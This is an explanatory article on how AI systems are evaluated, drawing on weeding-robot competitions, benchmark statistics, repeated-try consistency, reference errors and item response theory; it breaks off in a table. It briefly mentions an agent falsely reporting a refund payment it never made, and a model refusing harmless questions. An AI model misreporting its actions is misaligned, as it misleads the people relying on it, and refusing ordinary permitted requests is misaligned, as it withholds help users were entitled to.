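# How AI Systems Are Evaluated for Performance, Capability and Compliance with Ethical Requirements

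## What an evaluation of an AI system has to establish

Evaluating an AI system means testing it under known conditions and comparing its behaviour with a stated reference, so that a developer, buyer or public authority can judge how far to rely on it. Engineers evaluate speech recognisers, medical software, chatbots and robots in this way. Much of the method comes from metrology, the science of measurement, in which a number means little until one knows how a laboratory obtained it and whether another laboratory could reproduce it.

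A single number can leave out much of how well an AI system performs. A weeding robot, for example, drives along the crop rows, photographs the plants, sorts them into crop and weeds, and hoes out the weeds. Gerhards, Risser and colleagues report in *A comparison of seven innovative robotic weeding systems and reference herbicide strategies* that one robot removed 93% of the weeds in a German sugar beet field, but destroyed 39.5% of the beets in the same passes.

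A farmer cannot tell what the robot can do from the 93% figure, even when the crop loss is reported with it. The beets may have died because the neural network mistook seedlings for weeds, because the hoe strayed, or because soil buried them. Gerhards and colleagues suspect the network but did not test it separately. The farmer also cannot tell in which fields the figure would hold. A different robot in the same series of trials destroyed 0.9% of the crop on one occasion and 40.4% on another. Nor does the figure show whether the robot complied with the rules. The researchers measured plant counts, speed and cost, whereas the EU regulations in force at the time required a human to supervise even a fully autonomous machine.

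A full evaluation has to establish how well the system performs, what it can do, under which conditions those findings hold, and whether the system meets the rules that apply to it, such as requirements for transparency and explainability.

Performance is how well a system did on a given set of test cases, so the 93% applies to one field in 2021, where white goosefoot made up 44% of the weeds. An evaluator uses results to infer a capability, such as telling a young beet from a young goosefoot, which should carry over to a field with a different mix of plants.

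An AI system has to be tested under more conditions than a person does, according to *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, a 2021 chapter for the OECD by Guillaume Avrin of LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory. A driving examiner needs less than an hour, because a person who copes with a few typical situations will usually cope with those in between. An AI system may handle two similar situations and fail at a third that lies between them, so its evaluator has to test it at far more points across its whole range of use. Avrin bases this on his laboratory's practice and reports no experiment that measures the difference.

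### Models, systems and certificates

Evaluators also have to settle what they are testing. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), distinguishes the model from the system. The model is the core component, often a large language model. The system is the whole product built around it, including the documents it can look up, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can operate, and sometimes several cooperating agents. The same weakness shows up differently in a model and in the systems built on it. A bare model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the accounts may pay the wrong refund or report a payment it never made.

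Developers usually compare models on standard question sets, such as GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software). A high score on these does not carry over to the product, because retrieval, filters and long conversations each introduce new failures. The score can also understate the product's performance, since a good filter may stop an error that the model alone would have let through. Singapore AISI therefore recommends testing the system through the same interface as its users, with its real tools, memory and filters, but in an isolated environment where a test refund cannot affect a live account. Test cases should resemble the system's actual work, so software that writes medical notes should be tested on summarizing consultations rather than on multiple-choice questions. For an agent, the evaluator checks the steps as well as the outcome,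 including whether the agent did what it said it had done.

All this makes the result more relevant but harder to compare. If two hospitals each test a different note-taking system on their own cases, nobody can tell from the scores which system is better. Singapore AISI lists comparability as one of the open problems. Standard benchmarks are still useful for early screening.

*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), uses a related distinction from software engineering. Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification, while validation checks that it solves the user's problem. A weeding robot could meet its specified recognition rate and still leave the farmer without a crop. With machine learning, both checks extend to the data: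 "is the data right?" and "is it the right data?"

Certification is a further step. An evaluation produces measurements and an account of how the evaluator made them, whereas in certification a body attests that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Both test results and audits of documents and procedures can support that decision. Avrin (2023), in *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, names auditing and testing as the two generic approaches to assessment. LNE divides its services in the same way. Its test reports document how robust or explainable a system proved to be, while its process certificate covers how a company organises AI development, so a company could hold the certificate and still sell a system that performs badly.

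### The evaluation plan

According to Avrin's OECD chapter, every evaluation is based on a written plan with five parts. The examples in the table come from the ROSE Challenge, a French competition for weeding robots that ran from 2018 to 2021. *Validation de méthodologies d’évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's protocol.

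| Part of the plan | What it fixes | Example from weeding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The function or job under test | Clear weeds from a strip 10 cm wide along the crop row |
| Characteristics | The properties to measure or estimate, such as performance, safety or explainability | Weeds destroyed, crop plants spared, working speed |
| Metrics | The formulas that turn test results into scores | Percentage of the weeds present beforehand that the robot destroyed |
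| Test data or environment | The datasets, simulators or physical sites | Plots of maize and beans with weeds sown among them |
| Tools | The software for collecting, displaying and comparing results | A program that compares the robot's labels with those of human experts |

Most metrics measure how far the system's output is from a reference, also called ground truth, which comes from human experts or measuring instruments. Others measure something directly, such as the time a robot needs to finish a task.

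The organisation that pays for the campaign chooses the task, since it knows what it needs the system for. The evaluator then checks whether a test is feasible, which requires that someone can judge the criteria objectively, that participants may lawfully receive the data, and that the competing systems are similar enough to compare. Skipping these checks can cause a campaign to fail. In a later OECD chapter comparing the campaigns of LNE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro describe a NIST series on detecting and tracking topics in the news that ended early because its central concepts were vague and its goals exceeded what systems of the time could do. A dry run helps prevent such problems. ROSE held two, in which organisers and teams tried out the plots, the rules and the metrics, before its three actual campaigns.

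Avrin's list contains no pass mark, so someone still has to decide which scores are good enough. Where no accepted threshold exists, Singapore AISI suggests naming the failures that are intolerable at any frequency. For everything else, it suggests comparing the system with its previous version, similar products or people who do the same work.

### Component tests and task tests

An evaluation plan can test a single component or a whole task. A component test examines one function that is not useful by itself, such as working out where a robot is or detecting an obstacle. A task test examines the whole system on a job that someone would want done, without prescribing how the system does it. Robotics researchers call these tests functionality benchmarks and task benchmarks. For example, the task of finding an object and bringing it to a person uses localisation, mapping, navigation, obstacle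 avoidance, recognition and grasping.

A task test alone shows that the robot failed to bring the cup, but not which of those functions caused the failure. Component tests alone can show every part doing well even though the assembled robot does badly, because one part passes its small errors to the next or because the recognition software produces its result after the arm has already moved. Avrin concludes that an evaluator should combine a task test with component tests of the functions that matter most to the task.

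Isolating a component requires a specially designed test. To test the weeding tools in ROSE separately from the robots' ability to detect plants, the organisers put coloured plastic discs at the foot of the plants, yellow for weeds and blue for crop, which were easy to distinguish with any camera. If a robot still missed the weeds, the problem was with its tool or its aim. The robots worked without discs in another part of the field, where the evaluators judged the whole process from detection to hoeing.

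The two kinds of test can give very different results. For ROSE, Messina and colleagues give success rates of 60–90% for picking out plants in images and 20–80% for the complete weeding job. The two ranges use different measures, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but a buyer who had seen only the image results would have expected a better machine.

Component tests require a system with parts that can be tested separately. Older systems for translation or dialogue were chains of modules, and an evaluator could test each one. Developers now often train a single network to go from input to output, which tends to raise performance but leaves no intermediate outputs to measure. In Avrin's example, nobody can score how well a dialogue system trained this way picks out names, because no part of it outputs names. Evaluators of such systems rely more on the task test. Products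 built around a language model still have some separable parts, however, and an evaluator who finds leaked data can check whether it escaped through a tool or in the final answer.

### Conditions of a fair test

When several systems compete, or when a buyer will compare their scores later, the test also has to treat them alike. Avrin first requires an impartial evaluator, a trusted third party who knows how to measure systems of this kind and has no conflict of interest with any participant. Adel and colleagues explain that a developer's own testers may come under pressure from inside the organisation. Hiring an outsider does not remove all such pressure. LNE, for example, sells developers advice on metrics, evaluation methods and regulation as well as tests, so a reader of its reports has reason to ask which services a client bought.

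The test material must also be new to the systems. A learning system that has seen the questions can reproduce the answers without having the ability the test is meant to reveal. Avrin extends the rule to systems that do not learn, because their developers can tune the design to a test they know. A freshly sown field easily meets this condition. It is much harder to meet for language models, because developers train them on large parts of the public web, which include old test questions.

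Conditions must also be comparable. One competitor should not have to work in rain while another has sun, so the evaluator sets limits for the factors that affect results and decides in advance what to do when the weather exceeds them. In ROSE, the teams drew lots for their plots and for the order in which they photographed a shared row, and they took the photographs within a short time of each other. Conditions were harder to keep comparable between years. Health restrictions moved the 2020 campaign from early summer to October, and Regnier and colleagues concede that the different weather made its results harder to interpret.

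Finally, when the results appear, the evaluator should describe the test environment publicly and release the datasets, so that others can repeat the experiment. Under the rule about unseen material, data that have been released can no longer be used for a blind test, so an annual campaign needs new data of matching difficulty each year.

### The measurement laboratories

The approach grew out of public laboratories that had long measured weights, lengths and voltages. In 1996, NIST was running evaluation campaigns on speaker recognition and the transcription of broadcast news. It later added machine translation, video search, and robots for factories and emergency response. NIST calls this work measurement science, which means finding out what performance a task requires, defining metrics for it, and building the datasets, test objects and test methods. NIST also evaluated the metrics themselves,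 in a campaign that checked whether automatic scores for translation agreed with human judgement.

LNE has evaluated AI since 2008. It had carried out more than 950 evaluations by the time of Avrin's chapter and now reports more than 1,500, in fields including medicine, defence and autonomous vehicles. It adopted the division into component and task tests through RoCKIn, a European project on robot competitions, and the obstacle courses and handling tests in its robotics laboratory follow NIST designs. LNE is one of four bodies that coordinate the technical work of INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security.

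This record has gaps, partly because companies tend to pay for an evaluation only once a technology is fairly mature and has a promising market. Avrin notes that LNE has never assessed some abilities, such as social interaction, possibly because no client asked. A missing result is therefore weak evidence that systems lack the ability. When Messina and colleagues rated eight LNE and NIST campaigns on the same scales as 36 published benchmarks, the campaigns came closer to real life, while the benchmarks did better on automatic scoring, exact reproducibility and reliability. Neither group was a representative sample, but the pattern fits how the two arise, since a sponsor orders a campaign for one application and researchers build a benchmark for general use.

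NPL, the British counterpart, sees its contribution as quantifying uncertainty and tracing data and results to their origin. According to NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, continuing conformity checks probably belong to regulators or specialised bodies instead, and most metrology institutes lack the expertise to study a system's effects on organisations and society.

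### Characteristics beyond accuracy

What a complete evaluation should measure is itself a matter of agreement, and the most widely used list is American. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the institute is now revising, trust in an AI system rests on seven characteristics:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and does it consistently
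- safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountability and transparency: someone answers for it, and people can learn what it is and how it behaves
- explainability and interpretability: people can find out how it arrived at an output and what that output means
- privacy: it protects personal information
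- fairness: its makers look for harmful bias and keep it in check

NPL repeats the list in its position paper. NIST adds that developers have to balance the characteristics against one another for each system, so the list does not work as a checklist.

The items differ greatly in how well they can be measured, and Adel and colleagues divide the field by this criterion. Data quality, accuracy and the uncertainty of predictions matter for nearly every system, and evaluators have agreed metrics for many of these properties. Adaptability, bias and explainability matter in some applications more than in others, and are harder to put into numbers. This is partly because researchers took them up more recently, but a reason that is harder to overcome is that they depend on the person who receives the output. Two clinicians may disagree about whether the same explanation for a diagnosis is acceptable,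 even though the diagnosis itself is right or wrong regardless of who reads it.

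## Measuring performance against a reference

*Review of Challenge Initiatives* (Avrin, 2020) describes measurement against a reference as a cycle that organisers repeat at every campaign: they set the task, prepare the data or the test site, build the references, collect the outputs, compare them with the references, and analyse the errors. Choices at each step can change the final score. The plant-detection test of the ROSE Challenge is a good example because Regnier and colleagues recorded most of these choices.

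### From photographs to a list of errors

Each robot first drove along the same row and took at least five photographs per metre, without touching the plants. Its software then marked each plant it detected with a mask, the set of pixels it assigned to that plant, and labelled the plant as crop or weed. Each team had to hand in its photographs and labels soon after the run. Human experts annotated a random sample of 250 photographs only after the teams had handed in their work, so no team could have tuned its software to the reference.

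Evaluators of language models can rarely work in this order, because whoever writes a question usually writes its answer at the same time. They have to keep the questions and answers secret instead. In July 2026 NIST opened a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The ROSE annotators drew the smallest polygon that enclosed each visible plant and labelled the plant as crop, weed or, in rare cases, undetermined. They also noted its growth stage and, where they could tell, its species. They worked from the robots' photographs, so a plant the camera missed was also missing from the reference and did not count against the robot.

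Before counting errors, the evaluators had to decide which mask belonged to which polygon. Their software chose the one-to-one pairing that left the fewest pixels outside the overlaps. Two regions without a common pixel could not form a pair, but any overlap was enough. A robot therefore gained little in this score by outlining a plant exactly, although its hoe has to know where the stem is. Every plant then fell into one of four groups:

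- correct: a mask and a polygon form a pair and carry the same label
- confusion: they form a pair, but one says crop and the other weed
- false positive: a mask has no polygon to go with it
- miss, or false negative: a polygon has no mask to go with it

### Precision, recall and the error rate

Suppose the experts mark 200 plants. The robot finds 184 of them and misses 16. Of the 184 it finds, it labels 174 correctly and mislabels 10. It also reports 14 plants where there are none, which makes 198 reports in all.

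Precision is the share of the robot's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the plants in the reference that the robot found and labelled correctly. A team can easily raise one by letting the other fall. Software that reports only the plants it is nearly sure of will have high precision and low recall, while software that reports every green patch will have low precision and high recall. The F-measure combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. For example, 100% precision and 10% recall give an F-measure of 18%, whereas their ordinary average is 55%.

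The main metric in ROSE was the estimated global error rate, which is the total number of confusions, false positives and misses in all the images, divided by the number of plants in the reference.

| Metric | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct / all plants reported | 174/198 = 87.9% |
| Recall | correct / all plants in the reference | 174/200 = 87.0% |
| F-measure | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 87.4% |
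| Error rate, each confusion counted once | (confusions + false positives + misses) / plants in the reference | (10 + 14 + 16)/200 = 20% |
| Error rate as in ROSE, each confusion counted twice | (2 × confusions + false positives + misses) / plants in the reference | (20 + 14 + 16)/200 = 25% |

The last two rows describe the same robot and the same photographs. ROSE's organisers gave a confusion a penalty of 2 and the other errors a penalty of 1, so a reader who does not know the weights cannot interpret the rate. The double penalty is justified because a robot that takes a bean for a weed has both missed a bean and reported a weed that does not exist. Doubling the penalty also removes an incentive to guess. If the software sees a plant but cannot tell what it is, leaving it out adds a penalty of 1. Labelling it by coin toss would add only 0.5 on average if a confusion had a penalty of 1,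 but adds 1 on average when the penalty is 2, the same as leaving the plant out.

The error rate can exceed 100%, because nothing limits the number of false positives. A robot that reports no plants scores 100%, and one that finds every plant but swaps every label scores 200%. Subtracting the rate from 100% does not give the share of plants the robot got right.

When the evaluator calculates these figures for all plants together, none of them distinguishes a crop plant mistaken for a weed from a weed mistaken for a crop plant. If 60 of the 200 plants are beans and eight of the ten confusions are beans labelled as weeds, the hoe may destroy 13% of the crop. If only two of the confusions are beans labelled as weeds, it may destroy 3%. The error rate is 25% in both cases, so the ROSE protocol needs its separate results for crops and weeds as well as the overall score.

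### The ROSE trials

Three French ministries and the national research agency, ANR, launched the competition in 2017 under a plan to halve the use of pesticides. ANR selected four teams, called BIPBIP, PEAD, ROSEAU and WeedElec. LNE ran the evaluation with the agricultural research institute INRAE, on four hectares of INRAE's land at Montoldre in central France. The dry runs took place in 2018 and 2019. The organisers kept adjusting the protocol with the teams, for example by changing how densely they sowed the weeds.

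Each plot was 46.5 metres long and held either two rows of maize or three rows of beans. A contractor sowed weeds of different shapes among the crop: wild mustard and chamomile, which spread sideways, and ryegrass and goosefoot, which grow upright. Each team had 10 metres for adjusting its robot, 10 for the test of its weeding tool, and 23 for the complete job. The organisers treated one more plot with herbicide for comparison.

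For the tool test with the coloured discs, the organisers made every plot equally difficult by repeating the same patterns of one, two or three weed discs between neighbouring crop discs. A single weed disc lay more than 3 cm from the crop in two cases out of three and closer in the other, so each robot had to hoe near a crop disc equally often.

The score for this test consisted of two percentages, weeds destroyed and crop plants preserved, and people had to count the plants. The organisers trained them on matters such as how small a weed to count. Two people counted independently, and if their totals differed by more than 10%, a third settled the number. Smaller differences were left unresolved, and they affect the result. Suppose the counters find 100 weeds before the robot passes and 20 afterwards, so it appears to have destroyed 80%. If each count is off by 10% in opposite directions,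 the true figure could be as low as 76% (22 left out of 90) or as high as 84% (18 left out of 110).

In the test of the complete job, the counters returned about three days later, when a plant that the hoe had only shaken might have recovered. This test also covered decisions that the component tests left out. A team had to choose when to send in its robot, because very young weeds are hard to detect and older ones are hard to destroy, and the robot had to decide whether to attack a weed close to a crop plant. In 2020 the organisers also tried measuring working speed, energy consumption and level of automation.

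Regnier and colleagues wrote before the last campaign and describe the methods without giving scores. LaBRI, a computer science laboratory on the BIPBIP team, announced in *Challenge Rose-BipBip* that BIPBIP had won, but it gives no scores either. BIPBIP's machine was a compact electric hoeing unit that can be mounted on a robot or towed in a row behind a tractor (ANR, *ROSE*). A farmer can learn from the ranking which of the four machines did best on these plots, but not whether it was good enough to buy. The success rates that Messina and colleagues report for ROSE are more useful here, though they are wide ranges.

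### The METRICS competitions

The European Union paid for a broader successor, METRICS, which LNE coordinated. Its four competitions were for care robots, aerial and underwater inspection robots, weeding robots, and robots that help people assemble products. More than 100 teams took part and organisers tested more than 50 robots in the field, according to CORDIS's *Metrological Evaluation and Testing of Robots in International CompetitionS*, the project's last periodic report.

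Each competition had a dry run and two official campaigns, and every campaign had two rounds. In the field round, robots worked at a real site. In the "cascade" round, teams anywhere in the world ran their software on data that the robots had collected in the field, so research groups without a robot could compete on recognition alone. Bertoglio, Fontana and colleagues point out in *Quantitative Benchmarking in Agricultural Robotics* that organisers could compare the results directly where both rounds used the same test. The first cascade round for weeding used photographs from ROSE.

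The weeding competition, ACRE, kept the division into component and task tests and added components that ROSE had not measured, including navigation and the estimation of leaf area and biomass. Regnier and colleagues describe the navigation test as a fixed course in which the robot follows a straight row, turns, follows the next, turns again, and then follows a row that shifts sideways by 37.5 cm halfway along. Ten teams took part in the first official campaign and eleven in the second. The CORDIS report lists participants and publications rather than scores, so it is evidence that the method works in four very different fields, but not of how much the robots improved.

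### Error bars and clustered cases

A score from a sample of cases is only an estimate. The robot in the example found 184 of 200 plants, or 92%, and another 200 plants from the same field would have given a somewhat different figure. Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the true value plausibly lies. For a simple proportion, statisticians often calculate a 95% margin with this formula, in which p is the proportion and n the number of cases:

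margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.92 and n = 200, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the range is about 88% to 96%. If an evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. Halving the margin requires testing four times as many plants.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which plants in one photograph are not. They share the same light, soil and growth stage, and a shadow that hides one plant probably hides its neighbours. Ten plants from one photograph therefore carry less information than ten from different photographs. To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies the margin by the square root of

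1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of plants per photograph and ρ the correlation between their results. With ten plants per photograph and a correlation of 0.3, the expression equals 3.7 and the margin grows from 3.8 to 7.2 points. The 200 plants are then worth only about 54 independent ones, and the range runs from about 85% to 99%. If all ten plants in a photograph always shared the same fate, the correlation would be 1, the sample would amount to 20 cases, and the margin would be about 12 points. More photographs would narrow it, whereas more plants from the same photographs would help very little.

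Even the corrected margin accounts only for chance variation in the sample. An annotator who regularly mistakes young beets for weeds shifts the score in the same direction every time, and a larger sample does not average out that error. The margin also does not apply to other fields unless the evaluator sampled them too.

### A fixed benchmark or all questions like it

With language models, it is often unclear which quantity the error bar refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, addresses this problem. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that evaluators usually publish one percentage, by which they may mean either benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how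 well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

Suppose a model answers 184 of 200 questions correctly and would give the same answers on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 92%, with no margin of error. Its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy on questions of that kind in general, still has a margin of 3.8 percentage points, because the model might have scored higher or lower on a different set of 200 questions. Evaluators commonly calculate the margin from the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this gives a valid margin for generalised accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark when the data do not establish a difference in generalised accuracy. A buyer whose own questions are not in the benchmark needs the generalised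 figure.

Running each question several times narrows both margins, but the margin for generalised accuracy narrows only up to a point because the choice of questions still adds uncertainty. Keller and colleagues therefore recommend considering generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. These statistical models estimate the chance of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. For 22 language models and three benchmarks, they gave accuracies close to the plain averages, with narrower margins for generalised accuracy. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

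The technique also separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question, neither of which an average shows. The tested models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set that asked whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, their results were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but they did much better on some questions than on others. On the logical arguments, their answers to the same question varied more from run to run. To get a more precise score, an evaluator should therefore add new questions about tables, but would gain more from repeated runs on the logical arguments.

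### Consistency across repeated tries

Variation between runs also matters to users, who may ask a question only once. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses two terms from psychological testing: test-retest reliability for agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability for agreement between versions of a prompt that differ only in irrelevant details.

Scores on a whole benchmark also vary between evaluations. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) reports three complete evaluations of two models that operate computer programs, each on 55 tasks with 126 versions of the software that connects the model to the screen. One model's mean scores were 73.1, 70.8 and 70.5, and the other's were 63.4, 62.0 and 61.9. The gap between the models was far larger than these changes, so the same model led each time. Both models scored highest in the first evaluation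 and then hardly changed, which looks more like a difference in the set-up than chance. With this much variation, a two-point lead in a single evaluation would be weak evidence that one model is better.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google made consistency part of the metric in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change, for example, the names or the layout. Each model answered every question six times.

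The researchers calculated three scores for each question from c, the number of correct answers among the six. In the formulas, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero when b is larger than a.

- success on a single try: c / 6
- at least one success in four tries: 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)
- success on all four tries: C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries scores 83% on the single-try measure, 100% on the chance of at least one success, and 33% on the chance of four successes. The score for a family of four questions is the product of each question's chance of four successes, which gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed.

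| Model | Single try | At least one success in 16 | All 16 successful, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 100% | 79.1% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% ± 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% ± 6.0 |

The weakest model does almost as well as the strongest when one success is enough, but they are 74 points apart when every try must succeed. The five best models averaged 86% on that stricter test, compared with 96–98% on a single try. GPT-6.1 Sol is ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try and behind it on 16, though both differences are much too small, given the margins of error, to establish which model is better. Kelly and colleagues calculated most of these margins by repeatedly drawing whole families of questions at random, which accounts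 for the similarity between questions in a family.

The strict score falls quickly because a single failure in 16 tries fails a family. It would fall further if failures were independent. GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 97.3% on a single try, would then complete only about 65% of families without an error. It completed 87% because its failures were concentrated on a few questions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models can solve these tasks but do not do so reliably. Their evidence supports this more clearly for families of questions than for individual questions, because they count a model as able to solve a family if it answers any one of the four questions correctly once. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.9% if one success in four tries is enough and 97.5% if all four must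 succeed, so its result on a given question rarely changes between tries. It fails certain variants every time while solving others that appear equivalent. When such a model gets a question wrong, a user who asks again to check the answer will usually get the same wrong answer.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it, so the 86% is also not an estimate of how often models fail in everyday use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection is less likely to have worked against particular models, but the questions still tend to be difficult for language models.

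The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. If they had counted refusals as correct, the model's strict score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%. This choice makes sense for someone who needs an answer, but someone who mainly wants to avoid false answers would want refusals and false answers reported separately.

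The analysis of errors then gives developers details to work on that the overall score doesn't show. Misreading a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, most often because the model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Longer reasoning helped much more with symbols than with pictures. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

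### When the reference is wrong or disputed

All these calculations treat the reference as correct. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect system will score 98%. An error of that size hardly matters for a system that fails a third of the time, but it can account for much of the apparent difference between two very good systems.

Writing a sound reference is hard even for simple questions. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 families, each an original question and its variants, and kept the 251 whose original question at least three out of four people could solve. They then checked these and discarded 115, nearly half, because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, problems with automatic grading, or variants that changed the task.

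A majority vote does not guarantee a correct reference. Three of the four people asked about a fictitious event answered with the name of a real treaty. An evaluator using the most common human answer as the reference would have marked a model wrong for saying that the event never happened. On another question, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to errors by the person rather than problems with the question.

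Unexpected results can point to a faulty reference. If strong systems all fail the same item, it may be unusually difficult or its reference answer may be wrong, so someone has to review it. NIST suggests using estimates of item difficulty to find questions that need review. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a question about spatial relations, though they had little trouble with the other three variants. That question had already passed a manual check, so the researchers kept it.

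Comparing an output with a reference can introduce errors of its own. Kelly and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check whether each answer matched the reference. A model from another company then reviewed the rejected answers and classified about 3% of them (0.3% of all answers) as possibly correct or defensible. Because this review covered only rejected answers, it could not detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted, which would make the scores too high.

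When people create the reference, evaluators check it by having more than one person label the same items. In ROSE, two annotators independently labelled a random 10% of the images for each combination of team and plant type. The simplest measure is the percentage of labels on which they agree, but it can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each chose 90% of the plants at random and called them weeds, they would still agree on about 82% of the plants (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 90% would be only 8 percentage points more than chance would produce.

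Cohen's kappa corrects for this. NIST includes it in its online catalogue of AI metrics, with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the two annotators above, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kelly and colleagues also used kappa to check their error analysis, in which one language model had assigned a cause to each failure. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Chance agreement was low because there were many possible causes, so kappa was 0.81.

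High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, since two annotators can make the same mistake. The models that classified the errors might misread a picture in the same way, and Kelly and colleagues only spot-checked the labels by hand. In ROSE, software proposed an outline for each plant and the annotators corrected it, so two people who both accepted a poor outline would have agreed perfectly.

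When annotators disagree, the evaluator first has to find out why. Better training or a third opinion can correct carelessness or an unclear instruction, as in the ROSE plant counts. But sometimes a photograph does not contain enough information to identify a seedling's species. Forcing annotators to choose would then reward any system that happened to make the same guess, so the ROSE guidelines allowed the label "undetermined". Kelly and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, which gave them a cleaner reference but left the benchmark without the unclear cases that a system will encounter in use.

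## Characterising what a system is capable of

A system's score on a test depends on the test as much as on the system. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, illustrate this with Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta. It correctly answered 62% of about 3,800 questions that depended mainly on knowledge of the natural sciences. If a test designer added many copies of the 699 hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, even though the model and its answers would be the same.

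Real tests can differ even more. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version of this work published in *Nature*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on hard ones. Someone who had read only the first result and someone who had read only the second could easily disagree about whether the model can reason.

A system's capability should stay the same when only the questions change. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they have to infer it from the results. To do that, they need some account of how the system's ability and the difficulty of the questions together produce right and wrong answers.

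### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychologists developed such an account, item response theory, for school and university examinations. It places the person or system and the questions, called items, on one scale, and gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

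A system with an ability of 1 will succeed on 73% of items of difficulty 0 and 27% of items of difficulty 2, if the items all have a discrimination of 1. It should score about 64% on a test with 80 of the easier items and 20 of the harder ones, and about 36% on a test with 20 of the easier items and 80 of the harder ones.

In practice, the evaluator knows the score and estimates the ability from it by finding the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. When every item has a discrimination of 1, this is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. A score of 64 on the easier test and a score of 36 on the harder one therefore both give an estimated ability of about 1. The same score of 64 on the harder test would give an estimate of about 2.3.

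Discrimination matters because some items reveal little about ability. On an item of difficulty 0, a system with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, whatever the item's discrimination. A system with an ability of 1 has a 95% chance if the discrimination is 3, but only 55% if it is 0.2. An item with low discrimination might be ambiguous, or answering it correctly might be a matter of luck. The calculation gives more weight to items with high discrimination.

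Evaluators usually estimate an item's difficulty from the results of many systems, treating it as hard if few of them solve it. The ability and difficulty estimates have no meaning outside that group, since adding 1 to all of them would leave the predictions unchanged. They can also shift when new systems join the group. Zhou and colleagues argue that this matters little for people, whose abilities as a population change slowly, but a lot for language models, which developers replace every few months. An item that no system has tried has no difficulty estimate, so the ordinary form of the theory cannot predict which systems will solve it.

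The formula also assumes a single ability, so a system that is better on one item should be better on all of them. Language models often break this pattern, solving college-level mathematics but failing at simple arithmetic. Some versions of the theory allow for several abilities, but the evaluator then has to decide how many there are and which of them each item depends on.

### Theories of capability

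Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators make such choices whether or not they notice. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what being capable means, and most published evaluations don't state the theory they rely on. Jo and Wilson compare four theories, all drawn from the testing of people.

| Theory | What capability means |
|---|---|
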